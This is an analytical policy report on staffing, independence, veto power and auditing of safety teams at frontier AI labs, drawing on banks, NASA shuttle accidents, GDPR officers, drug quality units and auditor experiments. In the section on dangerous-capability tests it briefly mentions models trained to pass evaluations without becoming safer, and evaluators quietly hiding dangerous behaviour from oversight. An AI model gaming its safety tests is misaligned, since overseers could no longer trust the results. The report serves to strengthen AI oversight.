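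McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) compared companies' formal ethics programs with their records of breaking federal workplace safety rules. Companies with more developed programs, including written codes and ethics training, did not have fewer violations. McKendall and her colleagues suggested that some companies may use the programs to deflect blame.

Selection effects could mask a benefit in that study. A compliance program can reduce a company's liability, so companies that are in dangerous industries or already in trouble have the most reason to build one. Such a company could still have more violations than a safer competitor even if its program prevented some accidents. But the result gives legislators no evidence that training courses and written codes will be enough.

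### TD Bank and a budget that stayed flat

These findings don't mean that a company can safely underfund the people who check its conduct. In October 2024, TD Bank's US arm pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering program. The US arm and its parent agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties.

According to the US Justice Department, executives had applied what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets, including compliance's, weren't supposed to rise from year to year, even as the bank's profits and its exposure to criminals grew. The bank made no substantial update to its monitoring system between 2014 and 2022, although its own auditors and federal regulators repeatedly raised concerns. From 2018 to early 2024, the system failed to check 92 percent of the bank's transactions by volume, worth $18.3 trillion. Three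 criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

This is the best argument in banking for a required minimum. The bank already had a compliance department, and people inside and outside it knew about the problem. The department lacked the money to fix it because the executives who controlled the budget had decided that compliance would not grow with the business. A ratio would address that decision by requiring the compliance team to grow with the bank.

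But more people would have solved only part of TD Bank's problem. Investigators mostly follow up alerts from software, and the bank's software monitored 8 percent of transactions. The bank could have met a staffing ratio by hiring hundreds of investigators to review those alerts more thoroughly, while the other 92 percent of transactions went unchecked. A minimum for the whole compliance budget, including software, would have fitted the problem better, as would a rule about the share of transactions the bank had to monitor.

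TD Bank is also a single case, and it is famous because it went so badly. Prosecutors don't publish accounts of banks that kept their compliance budgets flat and avoided trouble, or of banks that spent generously and still missed a money launderer. The case shows that underfunding a compliance department can be disastrous, but not how large the department should be.

### Companies that choose and companies that have to be forced

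The bank studies measured titles, pay, reporting lines and committee meetings, but not the share of employees who worked in risk management. They therefore offer no estimate of what an extra percentage point of safety staff would do at an AI lab. They do suggest that a risk officer's standing and an attentive board matter more than whether the bank has a risk officer, but most of the evidence for this comes from banks that voluntarily gave their risk officers high standing.

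Selection matters a lot here because a mandate mainly affects companies that didn't volunteer. A bank that made its risk officer one of its five highest-paid executives in 2005 presumably wanted to hear from that person. The 14 banks that created risk committees because of Dodd-Frank had gone through the worst financial crisis in decades without creating one. A staffing ratio would likewise require the most hiring from the AI companies that have shown the least interest in safety staff, so the disappointing Dodd-Frank results are probably a better guide to a ratio's effects than Ellul and Yerramilli's more encouraging ones.

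Researchers would find the effects on AI labs even harder to test. With perhaps five companies covered, they couldn't make even the weak comparison that Balasubramanyan and colleagues made with four.

Pernell and colleagues' findings also suggest two risks as a lab's safety team grows. Safety staff who have to keep proving their worth to executives may present themselves as the people who get models released faster. And the engineers who build a model may stop looking for its dangers, because several hundred colleagues now have that job. The second problem would be especially serious in an AI lab, where the engineers who trained a model are often the first to see it do something strange. A lab could guard against it by making engineers assess the risks of their own work before the safety team does and holding them responsible for what they miss.

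## How safety specialists gain influence over daily decisions

The bank studies measured rank, pay and reporting lines, but specialists with the same formal position can differ widely in influence. Researchers who spent years watching risk managers and safety officers at work traced much of the difference to how these specialists spent their days.

### Two banks with similar risk departments

*How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) reports a five-year study of risk managers at two UK banks. *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013), written for business readers, describes two British banks, Saxon and Anglo. Their risk departments had equal influence in theory, but in practice Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own specialties.

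Saxon's risk managers kept looking for important problems, inside and outside the bank, that their expertise might help with. They then built tools, such as a quarterly risk report, that spread their way of thinking. They kept control of how the tools worked, but incorporated business managers' knowledge and made sure everyone could understand the results. Anglo's risk managers did only some of this well.

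*Do they look to you?* (2013), a blog post on how experts win influence, describes how one risk group went about it. The group gave divisional managers early drafts of its templates for scenario planning, an exercise in which managers work through how the business would cope with possible futures. The managers discussed the drafts with their senior staff, sent back comments, and could see their suggestions in the final version.

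A tool can also make its inventor unnecessary. CBS News' *How Box-Tickers Can Become C-Level Strategists* describes a working paper by researchers at Harvard and the London School of Economics, who followed a risk manager at a British bank for about a decade. She began by advising people one to one. By the end, the bank's management was using the risk department's scenario planning and early warning system in its quarterly performance reviews of divisional heads. The researchers concluded that such tools bring influence only if they feed into something top executives already care about and their makers stay involved in interpreting them. If divisional heads could have produced and read the warnings on their own, her methods would have spread through the bank without giving her a say in its decisions.

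The comparison covers only two banks, and a risk department can be visible throughout a bank without changing what the bank does. The comparison is also about influence, not losses, and an influential risk department can be wrong.

### Radiation officers and biosafety officers

The clearest comparison is *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015), a study of two groups of safety professionals at a large American research university over about two years. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological materials. The groups had similar qualifications and the same legal mandate, and they shared 71 laboratories, so the same scientists dealt with both.

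The biosafety officers concentrated on expert work. They reviewed research plans, read journals such as *Cell* and *The Lancet*, and visited each lab about once a year for inspections and training. They left waste collection, equipment checks and spills to contractors and lab staff. The radiation officers did all of those jobs themselves. They visited the labs two or three times a month to check for contamination with a Geiger counter, deliver supplies and collect waste.

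When the university reorganized its safety work, the scientists complained repeatedly to managers about the biosafety officers but never about the radiation officers, though they grumbled about both in private. Managers used the complaints to make the biosafety officers write down their procedures, which other people could then apply without them. The radiation officers kept control of their work.

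Huising attributes the difference to what the radiation officers gained by doing menial jobs. They knew which labs were careless and which researchers needed only a little teasing. An officer with 40 years at the university watched for labs that were tense because they were close to publishing, which was when people made mistakes. The biosafety officers knew the science but not the daily work. One gave a student the wrong answer about where to throw away a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material, a routine problem in these labs.

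The radiation officers also made compliance easier. At a meeting about moving several labs, attendees spent 70 minutes establishing that the biosafety officers wouldn't move biological material themselves and that the department would have to pay outside technicians. A radiation officer then said he could cover his part in under five minutes. If the labs stopped using radioactive material two days before the move, his group would check, pack and move everything. A faculty member thanked him afterwards and began to support his work.

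Huising's study doesn't show that the labs handled radiation more safely than germs. The university's records showed no serious problem with either group before the reorganization, so the main difference is in complaints, and scientists might also complain less about an officer who overlooks more. But Huising saw the radiation officers correct people face to face, so leniency doesn't fully explain the difference. The officers also had the advantage of a Geiger counter, which can settle an argument about contamination on the spot. AI evaluators have no equally convincing way to support their concerns about what a model might do next year.

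### Keeping practice close to the rules

The reorganization began after US Environmental Protection Agency inspectors spent five days at the university in 1999 and recorded more than 3,000 violations of hazardous waste law, although the university had no history of spills or leaks. The university agreed to build a management system of manuals, checklists, training and databases. Huising and Silbey followed this effort for six years in *Governing the gap* (2011). Even with plenty of money and sincere support from senior leaders, the written system couldn't cover everything that happened in more than 500 laboratories.

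Front-line compliance staff talked openly about where practice departed from the rules and asked anyone who might know why, regardless of rank or department. They then combined the different accounts to work out a fix that people could accept. This kept the labs "close to compliant", which Huising and Silbey consider the realistic goal, since no rule fits every situation.

They think this kind of work needs at least outside pressure, unscheduled time, and managers who leave the details to the people doing it. A staffing ratio would supply some outside pressure, but depending on how a regulator enforced it, it could easily use up the unscheduled time. If safety staff had to assign every hour to an approved category so that an inspector could check the count, they would struggle to justify an afternoon of wandering around asking engineers what was bothering them.

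Senior managers at the university couldn't see this work either. A cost-cutting executive at an AI lab might therefore eliminate it without noticing, while keeping the checklists and the headcount.

### Making a dangerous-capability test count

Suppose an AI lab's policy requires testing every new model before release to see whether it could help someone with no training in biology make a dangerous pathogen. The policy guarantees the test, but whether the result changes anything depends largely on what the evaluators do in the months before.

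Safety specialists need to know about the model early. If they hear of it ten working days before launch, they have half the time the EU's code recommends as the norm, and the company may already have promised customers a date. If they join the planning before training starts, they can reserve chips, try the test on unfinished versions of the model, and warn managers while a delay would still cause little disruption.

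Evaluators also need engineers to respect their technical work. A model may do badly on a test because the evaluators gave it poor instructions or the wrong software tools, and a reassuring score then means very little. A bug may also produce an alarming score. If evaluators find these faults before the engineers do, the engineers will take the final result more seriously. Evaluators have to know how people at their lab actually run the model being tested because, as the biosafety officers discovered, reading the latest papers isn't enough.

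Evaluators have a reason to be around between tests if they provide useful services. They could maintain the software that engineers use to run their own experiments, or find out why a model keeps stopping halfway through a task. These services are the nearest equivalent to collecting radioactive waste. Unlike waste collection, though, they may speed up the work that evaluators are supposed to check, since a model that no longer stops halfway is more capable.

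The test then has to become part of the release process. The lab could set its release software to block any launch without a recorded result, and put that result on the agenda of the meeting that approves the launch. Evaluators could ask engineers to comment on a draft of the test, as the bank's risk group did with its templates, but fix the danger threshold before anyone has seen a score. Evaluators should also attend the meeting. If the test becomes a pass mark that a product team can produce alone, the team may learn to train models that pass without becoming any less dangerous, and nobody at the meeting will be able to tell.

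Finally, evaluators need allies among managers, because some important conversations will happen with no evaluator present. If evaluators saved a product manager's last launch from an embarrassing failure, that manager may argue for a two-week delay when the chief executive wants to go ahead.

However, the radiation officers mostly used their goodwill to get small things, such as a locked freezer or a properly cleaned container. A company that holds back a frontier model for three months could lose a lot of money and its lead over a competitor. Good relations can get evaluators early access and honest answers, but they probably can't secure such a delay unless somebody also has the formal power to impose it.

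### What closeness costs

Evaluators who work this closely with engineers may start to share their views. One radiation officer explained the advantage of fixing problems quietly inside the lab: "No one complains, there is no record", and the officer keeps a good reputation with the researchers. In Huising's view, this helps explain why the group kept its authority, but it is also a serious weakness for the public. If an evaluator and an engineer quietly patch a dangerous behavior before the formal test, outsiders can't learn that it occurred, and the team building the next model may repeat the mistake.

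Favors also create obligations on both sides. Suppose the pathogen test flags a dangerous model 80 percent of the time. The training team asks the evaluators to rerun any test that raises a flag and to accept the lower score. The evaluators agree, because tests do go wrong and the training team has been helpful for months. A dangerous model is now caught only if both runs flag it, which happens 64 percent of the time if the runs are independent (0.8² = 0.64). The concession therefore raises the share of dangerous models that get through from 20 to 36 percent.

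Banks faced the same conflict just before the financial crisis. *Chief Risk Officers at Crunch Time* (Mikes, 2008) is a study of senior risk officers at 15 international banks, conducted between June 2006 and June 2007. Their role had expanded dramatically, and corporate governance guidelines were urging them to act as partners to the business as well as to control its risks. Their larger role did not prevent the crisis, though the timing doesn't prove that partnership made them too lenient. Huising and Silbey review decades of research on a similar problem in government, where regulatory agencies ended up serving the interests they were meant to control.

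Keeping specialists at a distance doesn't make them independent, though. The biosafety officers rarely visited the labs, yet they were eager for the approval of the professors in charge. Huising watched one officer dash across a street, narrowly missing a car, to say hello to a famous scientist. A specialist who sees the engineers once a year may be as reluctant to offend them as one who works alongside them, and will know less about their work.

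One possible remedy is to rotate evaluators to a different model team every year or two, before their loyalties become too strong. The field studies compared existing groups and didn't test remedies, so it is hard to say how often evaluators should move. Rotation would certainly lose some of the local knowledge that made the radiation officers effective. It also works badly at a company that trains only one or two frontier models at a time, because evaluators would have few other teams to join.

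Splitting the evaluator's role between two groups looks more promising. One group would work beside the engineers and build and run the test. The other, who had no part in developing the model and whose pay didn't depend on its launch, would set the threshold in advance, decide on any reruns and judge the result. The main weakness is that the judges would know only what the first group passed on, and engineers may stop talking to evaluators who report everything they hear.

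A lab could reduce that problem by agreeing on what evaluators must report. They would record any result above the danger threshold, any rerun and any fix to a dangerous behavior where the judges can read it, but could keep minor lapses within the team. The radiation officers made a similar distinction informally when they chose not to make an issue of a coffee cup in a lab's trash. With a written rule, people who have reasons to be lenient would no longer decide whether to report serious cases.

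### What a sudden quota would do

A staffing ratio can add people much faster than they can earn trust. The example lab had 170 safety staff and needed 367 more to reach 10 percent, so new hires would make up 68 percent of the enlarged team. The risk manager in the working paper took about a decade to build her position. When the next model was ready for testing, most of the new hires would still be learning which engineers to ask.

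Safety staff would also compete for the same engineers' time. Suppose 50 engineers understand the newest model well, and every member of the safety team wants an hour a week with one of them. Each engineer would spend 3.4 hours a week answering questions if the team had 170 people, and almost 11 hours if it had 537. The engineers would probably ask for a written form instead, and the safety team would end up working much as the biosafety officers did, sending out requirements and coming by for inspections. A regulator might even prefer this, because forms are easy to count.

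But a safety team can be too small to build relationships. The radiation officers could handle everything from licenses to leaking sinks because the university paid for enough of them. An evaluation team with three people and a launch every month has no time for useful services or unscheduled conversations. Extra staff could let the team work more closely with developers, if managers used them that way. Engineers who transferred from model development would already know whom to ask, although they would also still feel loyal to their old teams.

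How fast the minimum rises matters more here than the final percentage. If it rose by one point a year, each of the example lab's 53 first-year hires could work alongside a different experienced colleague, and more than a hundred experienced staff would remain unpaired. The new hires could take part in a full release before they had to argue against one.

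## Reporting lines, job protection and the power to stop a release

Even evaluators on good terms with engineers can be easy for a company to ignore. How easy depends on whom they report to, who sets their pay and can dismiss them, what information they can demand, and what they can block. A company can meet a staffing ratio without making evaluators harder to ignore in any of these ways.

If evaluators report to the executive responsible for the launch, every warning has to pass through the person with the most to lose from it. That executive can soften the warning or withhold it until the model is released, and the board may never learn that anyone disagreed. The few banks whose risk officers reported to the board rather than the chief executive did much better in the financial crisis.

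Reporting directly to the board does little to protect an evaluator if the chief executive still decides their bonus and can dismiss them. AI labs also often pay staff partly in shares, so a safety researcher who delays a release may lose money even if nobody threatens them.

Without a right to information, safety staff can check only what the developers choose to show them. They might test an older version of the model than the one the company releases, or never hear about a model that engineers already use internally.

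Safety staff who can't block a release are advisers. Even if an evaluator has a secure job, full information and access to the board, the company can still release a model without their agreement. But the power to block a release is useless to someone who learns of the release afterwards, and few people will use that power if their manager can dismiss them for it.

### NASA's "silent safety program"

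The US space agency, NASA, lost two space shuttles 17 years apart, and investigators found similar weaknesses in its safety organization both times.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in a teleconference that the O-rings might fail in cold weather, but their managers overruled them.

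The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, titled a chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the prelaunch teleconference, and the team that made the main decisions during the countdown did not include one.

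Part of the problem was that NASA had too few safety staff. The chief engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth, together about a third of a full-time job. At Marshall, the safety workforce shrank as the number of flights rose, apparently because managers thought "routine" flights needed less checking.

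The safety staff who remained often worked for the people they were supposed to check. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for getting the shuttle ready to fly.

Safety staff also missed a trend in NASA's own records. One of the first nine shuttle flights had O-ring trouble in the joints between booster segments, compared with more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last. Marshall's reliability director said afterwards that if his staff had put the figures together properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you."

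In 1983, NASA stopped requiring its centers to report most safety problems to the shuttle program's managers at the Johnson Space Center. Johnson's safety director had proposed the change to simplify the paperwork.

NASA even had a formal way to stop a launch. After severe O-ring damage on a flight in 1985, Marshall imposed a "launch constraint" on the next six flights, meaning it considered the problem serious enough to justify not launching. But Marshall didn't tell the program's managers elsewhere, although the rules required it. The booster project's manager could also waive the constraint himself, and did so before each flight.

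A staffing ratio might have prevented the cuts at Marshall, but it wouldn't have changed whom the safety staff worked for, put them on the teleconference, or stopped the booster manager from waiving a launch constraint he had set himself.

### Columbia and the return of the same faults

The Rogers Commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986 but didn't give its head that authority, and safety staff at the field centers still got most of their funding from the programs they checked. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, objected to this in 1990, but NASA left the funding as it was.

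Columbia broke up during its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing another seven people. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says the safety organization depended on the shuttle program for both money and analysis, though the board had expected to find a vigorous one. The program "bought" safety services from the centers, so it could decide how much checking to buy. The program's manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety but had a safety staff of one. An official at Johnson represented the center, the program and headquarters simultaneously, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

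Safety staff had gained a much larger formal role since 1986. The headquarters safety office signed the certificate of flight readiness before each launch, and safety staff sat on the team that managed each mission. But they couldn't do their own detailed analyses, so they had to either approve the program's engineering or argue against people who almost always knew more. During Columbia's last flight, while engineers worried about the foam, the safety staff were largely silent in the team's meetings.

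This is the best evidence that all four features are needed together. The headquarters office reported to the top, and NASA needed its signature to launch, but the office lacked the information to know when to refuse to sign.

In 2002, a task force suggested that an independent safety office hold one of "three keys" needed to certify a launch. The Columbia board considered this an imperfect solution and went further, recommending an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, alone grant exceptions to them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

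The board's main model was Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion and had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, which makes it harder for an impatient superior to replace them. The board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force. About 2.9 percent of Air Force launches failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial ones. The Air Force may also buy more reliable rockets and spend more on each, so the gap may overstate what verification achieved.

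### What NASA did next

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted a detailed plan for the new authority before the shuttle flew again. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center, which it described as providing independent testing, analysis and review across the agency (NASA, 2004). This gave people outside the shuttle program the means to check its engineering.

An independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 pre-flight recommendations, according to BTW Media. When the shuttle returned to flight in July 2005, its fuel tank shed another large piece of foam. In 2005 and 2006, NASA reorganized its technical authority to give engineering and safety officials their own chains of command, separate from the programs. These officials could appeal a disagreement as far as the administrator.

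Those officials soon used their new position. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both opposed launching Discovery because foam might again damage the shuttle. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. The two officials recorded their objections but didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right, since risky launches usually succeed. But he knew who disagreed and why when he made the decision. In 1986, NASA's top officials hadn't heard about the engineers' warning before Challenger launched.

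It is hard to tell from the shuttle's later record how much these reforms helped. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the last 22. Even if the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three ((1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 0.68).

### Data protection officers, who can advise but not block

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives one kind of compliance specialist, the data protection officer, unusually strong protection. Articles 37 to 39 require public bodies, and companies whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data, to appoint one. The employer must give the officer adequate resources and involve them in good time in every data protection issue. It may not tell them how to do the job, or dismiss or penalize them for doing it. The officer reports directly to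 top management. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The officer has no veto, though. An employer can hear the advice, reject it and go ahead.

The European Data Protection Board's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024) shows how this works in practice. It combines investigations by 25 data protection authorities, which received 17,490 completed questionnaires, mostly from employers and the rest from officers. The two groups gave noticeably different answers:

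| Average across national surveys | Employers' answers | Officers' answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employer always involves the officer in data protection issues | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| Officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| Employer follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |

Employers may be flattering themselves, but most authorities surveyed only one of the two groups, so some of the difference may be between countries.

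Dismissal or punishment seems to be rare. No more than 4.35 percent of respondents in any country reported it, although an employer that had illegally punished its officer would be unlikely to admit it. Instructions to the officer on how to do the job, which are also illegal, were more common. In the median country, about 14 percent of respondents acknowledged them.

In authorities' surveys of private companies, an average of 91 percent of respondents considered the officer's resources sufficient, compared with 66 percent in surveys of public bodies. In the median country, fewer than half of the officers worked full time. Fewer than half of the officers with a budget controlled it themselves. One authority warned that officers who do not control their budget may hesitate to criticize their employer for fear of a cut.

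Officers most often reported to top management once or twice a year, and about 17 percent of respondents expected no reports at all. Only about a third of employers always recorded their reasons for rejecting an officer's advice. An AI lab that reported as rarely could release several models between safety reports.

In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents placed the data protection officer in top management, which ought to help the officer influence decisions. But a senior role can also create a conflict of interest. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in X-Fab Dresden, that officers may have one if they also decide why and how the organization uses personal data, since they would be checking their own decisions.

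The GDPR's protection of data protection officers may come to cover fewer organizations. McDermott Will & Schulte's *EU proposes sweeping reforms to the GDPR, cookie rules, Data Act* (2025) describes wide-ranging amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify compliance. According to the Council of the EU's *German comments* (2026), Germany wants to go further and let lawmakers exclude small and medium-sized firms and low-risk data processing from the GDPR. The GDPR would not require organizations outside its scope to appoint an officer.

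### Drug quality units, which can reject a batch

US drug law takes almost the opposite approach. A regulation, 21 CFR 211.22, requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. The unit can also examine production records and must approve any procedure that affects a drug's quality or purity. If a company breaks the manufacturing rules, the law treats its drugs as adulterated, even if nobody finds anything wrong with them. A plant manager therefore can't lawfully ship a batch over the unit's objection.

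But the regulation doesn't protect the unit's staff from dismissal. Cheryl Eckard, a quality manager at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, went to its plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico, in 2002 to help fix problems that government inspectors had found. According to her later lawsuit, she discovered much worse ones and urged the company to stop shipping the plant's drugs and tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company dismissed her in 2003. In 2010, it agreed to pay $750 million, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty to distributing adulterated drugs.

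Managers can also work around the quality department. Emergent BioSolutions made Covid-19 vaccines at a plant in Baltimore under intense pressure to deliver, and contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that staff had removed the quality department's "hold" tags from containers shortly before an FDA visit. Manufacturers eventually had to destroy nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine from the plant.

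Less dramatic failures are common. Year after year, one of the most frequent findings in FDA drug inspections is that a quality unit lacks adequate written procedures or doesn't follow them.

Quality units nonetheless reject batches routinely, whereas nobody at an AI lab routinely rejects models. A factory may make hundreds of batches a year, so discarding one is a modest loss. The unit also compares each batch with limits for purity and strength that it approved before production. A frontier developer may have only a few major releases a year, each worth a large share of its revenue, and its evaluators have no agreed test for whether a model is safe enough. A legal power to reject models would therefore be harder to use in an AI lab, and its holder would need stronger job protection than a drug company's quality staff have.

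### Who can overrule whom in AI labs

Frontier developers have formal safety roles, but mostly under policies they wrote themselves and can change.

| Company | Who makes the release decision | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Board of directors |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Board-level safety committee |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Google's management |
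| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | More senior executives and the board |

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July creates a responsible scaling officer, who carries out the policy and approves relevant decisions about developing and releasing models. Every three to six months, the company's experts draft a report on the risks of its models. The chief executive and the officer decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for releases. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint directors.

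If both signatures are required, the officer has a veto. But the policy has no rule on what happens if the two signatories disagree, who sets the officer's pay, or who can dismiss the officer. In 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but also owns shares in the company, and a chief science officer helps develop the models, which is close to the conflict of interest in the X-Fab case.

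The board and the Trust must approve a risk report in advance in one situation, when Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger competitors' models already create. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts this among the policy's "special cases". The extra check is sensible because a company in a race will find that argument tempting. But if Anthropic wrongly concludes that the risk is low, its report doesn't need this approval.

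The Trust gained some access to independent information in April 2026, when Anthropic let it request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The Trust has no general power to stop a release. It could appoint different directors, who could replace the chief executive, but that would probably take longer than a launch. Anthropic also disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

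Employees can also report violations of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to retaliate. Complaints about the responsible scaling officer must go to at least one board member.

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate can reject that recommendation and accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can then reverse the decision.

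Of the safety bodies at the four companies, that committee has the clearest authority to stop a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. OpenAI would find it harder to abandon an agreement with state officials than to edit its own policy. The committee also belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the board of the for-profit company. But its members are part-time directors who rely heavily on OpenAI's staff to tell them what is wrong with a model, much as NASA's headquarters safety office relied on the shuttle program.

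Formal authority over executives also has practical limits. OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after nearly all employees threatened to leave.

Google DeepMind and Microsoft leave these decisions to managers. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability, internal bodies, including an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg, review and approve the company's response. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, staff send a risk assessment and a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance, who make the final decision. Neither framework gives an independent safety officer a veto.

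California's SB 53 makes a developer's published safety framework binding. But Anthropic handles such legal requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise in that policy isn't automatically enforceable.

### Whether a veto makes a company too cautious

A safety officer with a veto may use it too often, because people will blame the officer for a disaster but hardly notice a useful product that came out late or never. Suppose a release would bring society $1 billion in benefits but might cause $100 billion in harm. The release is worth the risk if the probability of harm is below 1 percent. An officer who expects all the blame for a disaster but only a tenth of the credit for a success would block it at any probability above 0.1 percent.

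The chief executive's incentives are skewed the other way. If the company gets all of the benefit but would pay for only a tenth of the harm, the chief executive would go ahead at any probability of disaster up to 10 percent. With these invented numbers, needless caution can cost society at most $1 billion per release, while a release with a 10 percent chance of disaster has an expected net cost of $9 billion. The comparison would change if the model were likely to cure a major disease or if the worst plausible harm were much smaller.

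Most of the known cases involve too little caution. NASA's safety office signed off on Columbia's last launch, and Emergent's quality department failed to keep control of its own hold tags. But the evidence is skewed toward such cases, because investigators write long reports about accidents and not about delays to launches that would have been safe.

A company can limit needless delays without removing the officer's veto. It could require the officer to name the condition that would end the delay, such as a repeat of a failed test after engineers have fixed the model, so that the officer couldn't block a release forever over a vague worry. The company could also let the board overrule the officer, provided the board gave its reasons in writing. This is roughly what happened with Discovery in 2006.

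A veto might also shift responsibility to the wrong people. Engineers may become less careful, as bank managers perhaps did once they had risk officers, and a chief executive could point to the officer's signature after an accident. Naval Reactors deals with the first problem by making the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety, instead of leaving it to separate overseers. American drug law deals with the second problem. Since *United States v. Park*, a 1975 Supreme Court case, prosecutors have been able to charge executives who had the authority to prevent a violation, even if they took no direct part in it, and a quality unit's approval doesn't automatically protect them.

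The objection about competition is harder to answer. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the world could be less safe, because the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This may be true, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to release a model. The strength of the argument depends on how far ahead competitors are and how long the delay would last. A lab would rarely lose its position by holding a release for two weeks to repeat a failed test, but it might if the halt were indefinite. A law requiring the same stop authority at every frontier developer would weaken the objection, though it wouldn't bind companies in other countries.

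## Audits and evaluators placed inside the company

A law could set a safety staffing ratio and give safety staff secure jobs and a veto over releases, but an assessor would still have to check that labs complied. The assessor might work for the state, a private audit firm or the lab itself. Evidence from other industries suggests that what assessors report depends heavily on who hires them.

### What an auditor could check

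The simplest audit calculates the ratio from the payroll, which confirms that the people exist and that the company pays them. But a payroll audit alone cannot distinguish a lab that reached 10 percent by changing job titles from one that hired safety researchers.

A better audit would look at what the staff do. The auditor could interview randomly chosen employees and read the code and documents they produced in a randomly chosen month. The month should be random because a lab could temporarily move people into safety work when staff are counted, much as nursing homes added staff around inspections. Crude cheating would be easy to catch. If the example lab gave safety titles to 330 existing employees, they would make up two thirds of its 500 safety staff, and 20 random interviews would reach about 13 of them. Interviews would be less helpful in deciding how to count a researcher whose work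 makes models both safer and easier to sell.

Neither audit shows whether anyone used the safety team's work. To check that, an auditor would have to pick a serious finding, such as a test in which a model helped design a pathogen, and trace who received it, whether anyone softened it, and whether it reached the people approving the release before they made their decision. At NASA, this kind of audit could have revealed that Marshall hadn't told the shuttle program's managers about its launch constraint. Establishing whether a finding changed the decision is harder and requires separate indicators of influence.

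To trace a finding, the auditor would need meeting minutes, internal messages and unreleased test results, which labs guard much more closely than their payrolls. Tracing also requires more judgment than counting employees, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audit

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Private auditors visit each plant three times, measure its pollution and report to the state regulator. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

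Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their two-year experiment randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new audit system. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random instead of letting the plants choose, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Engineers repeated a random sample of each auditor's measurements at the same plants, and in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

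Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. An implausible number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new systems, and they too made fewer false reports under the new one. The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution but had no reason to report it accurately under the old system.

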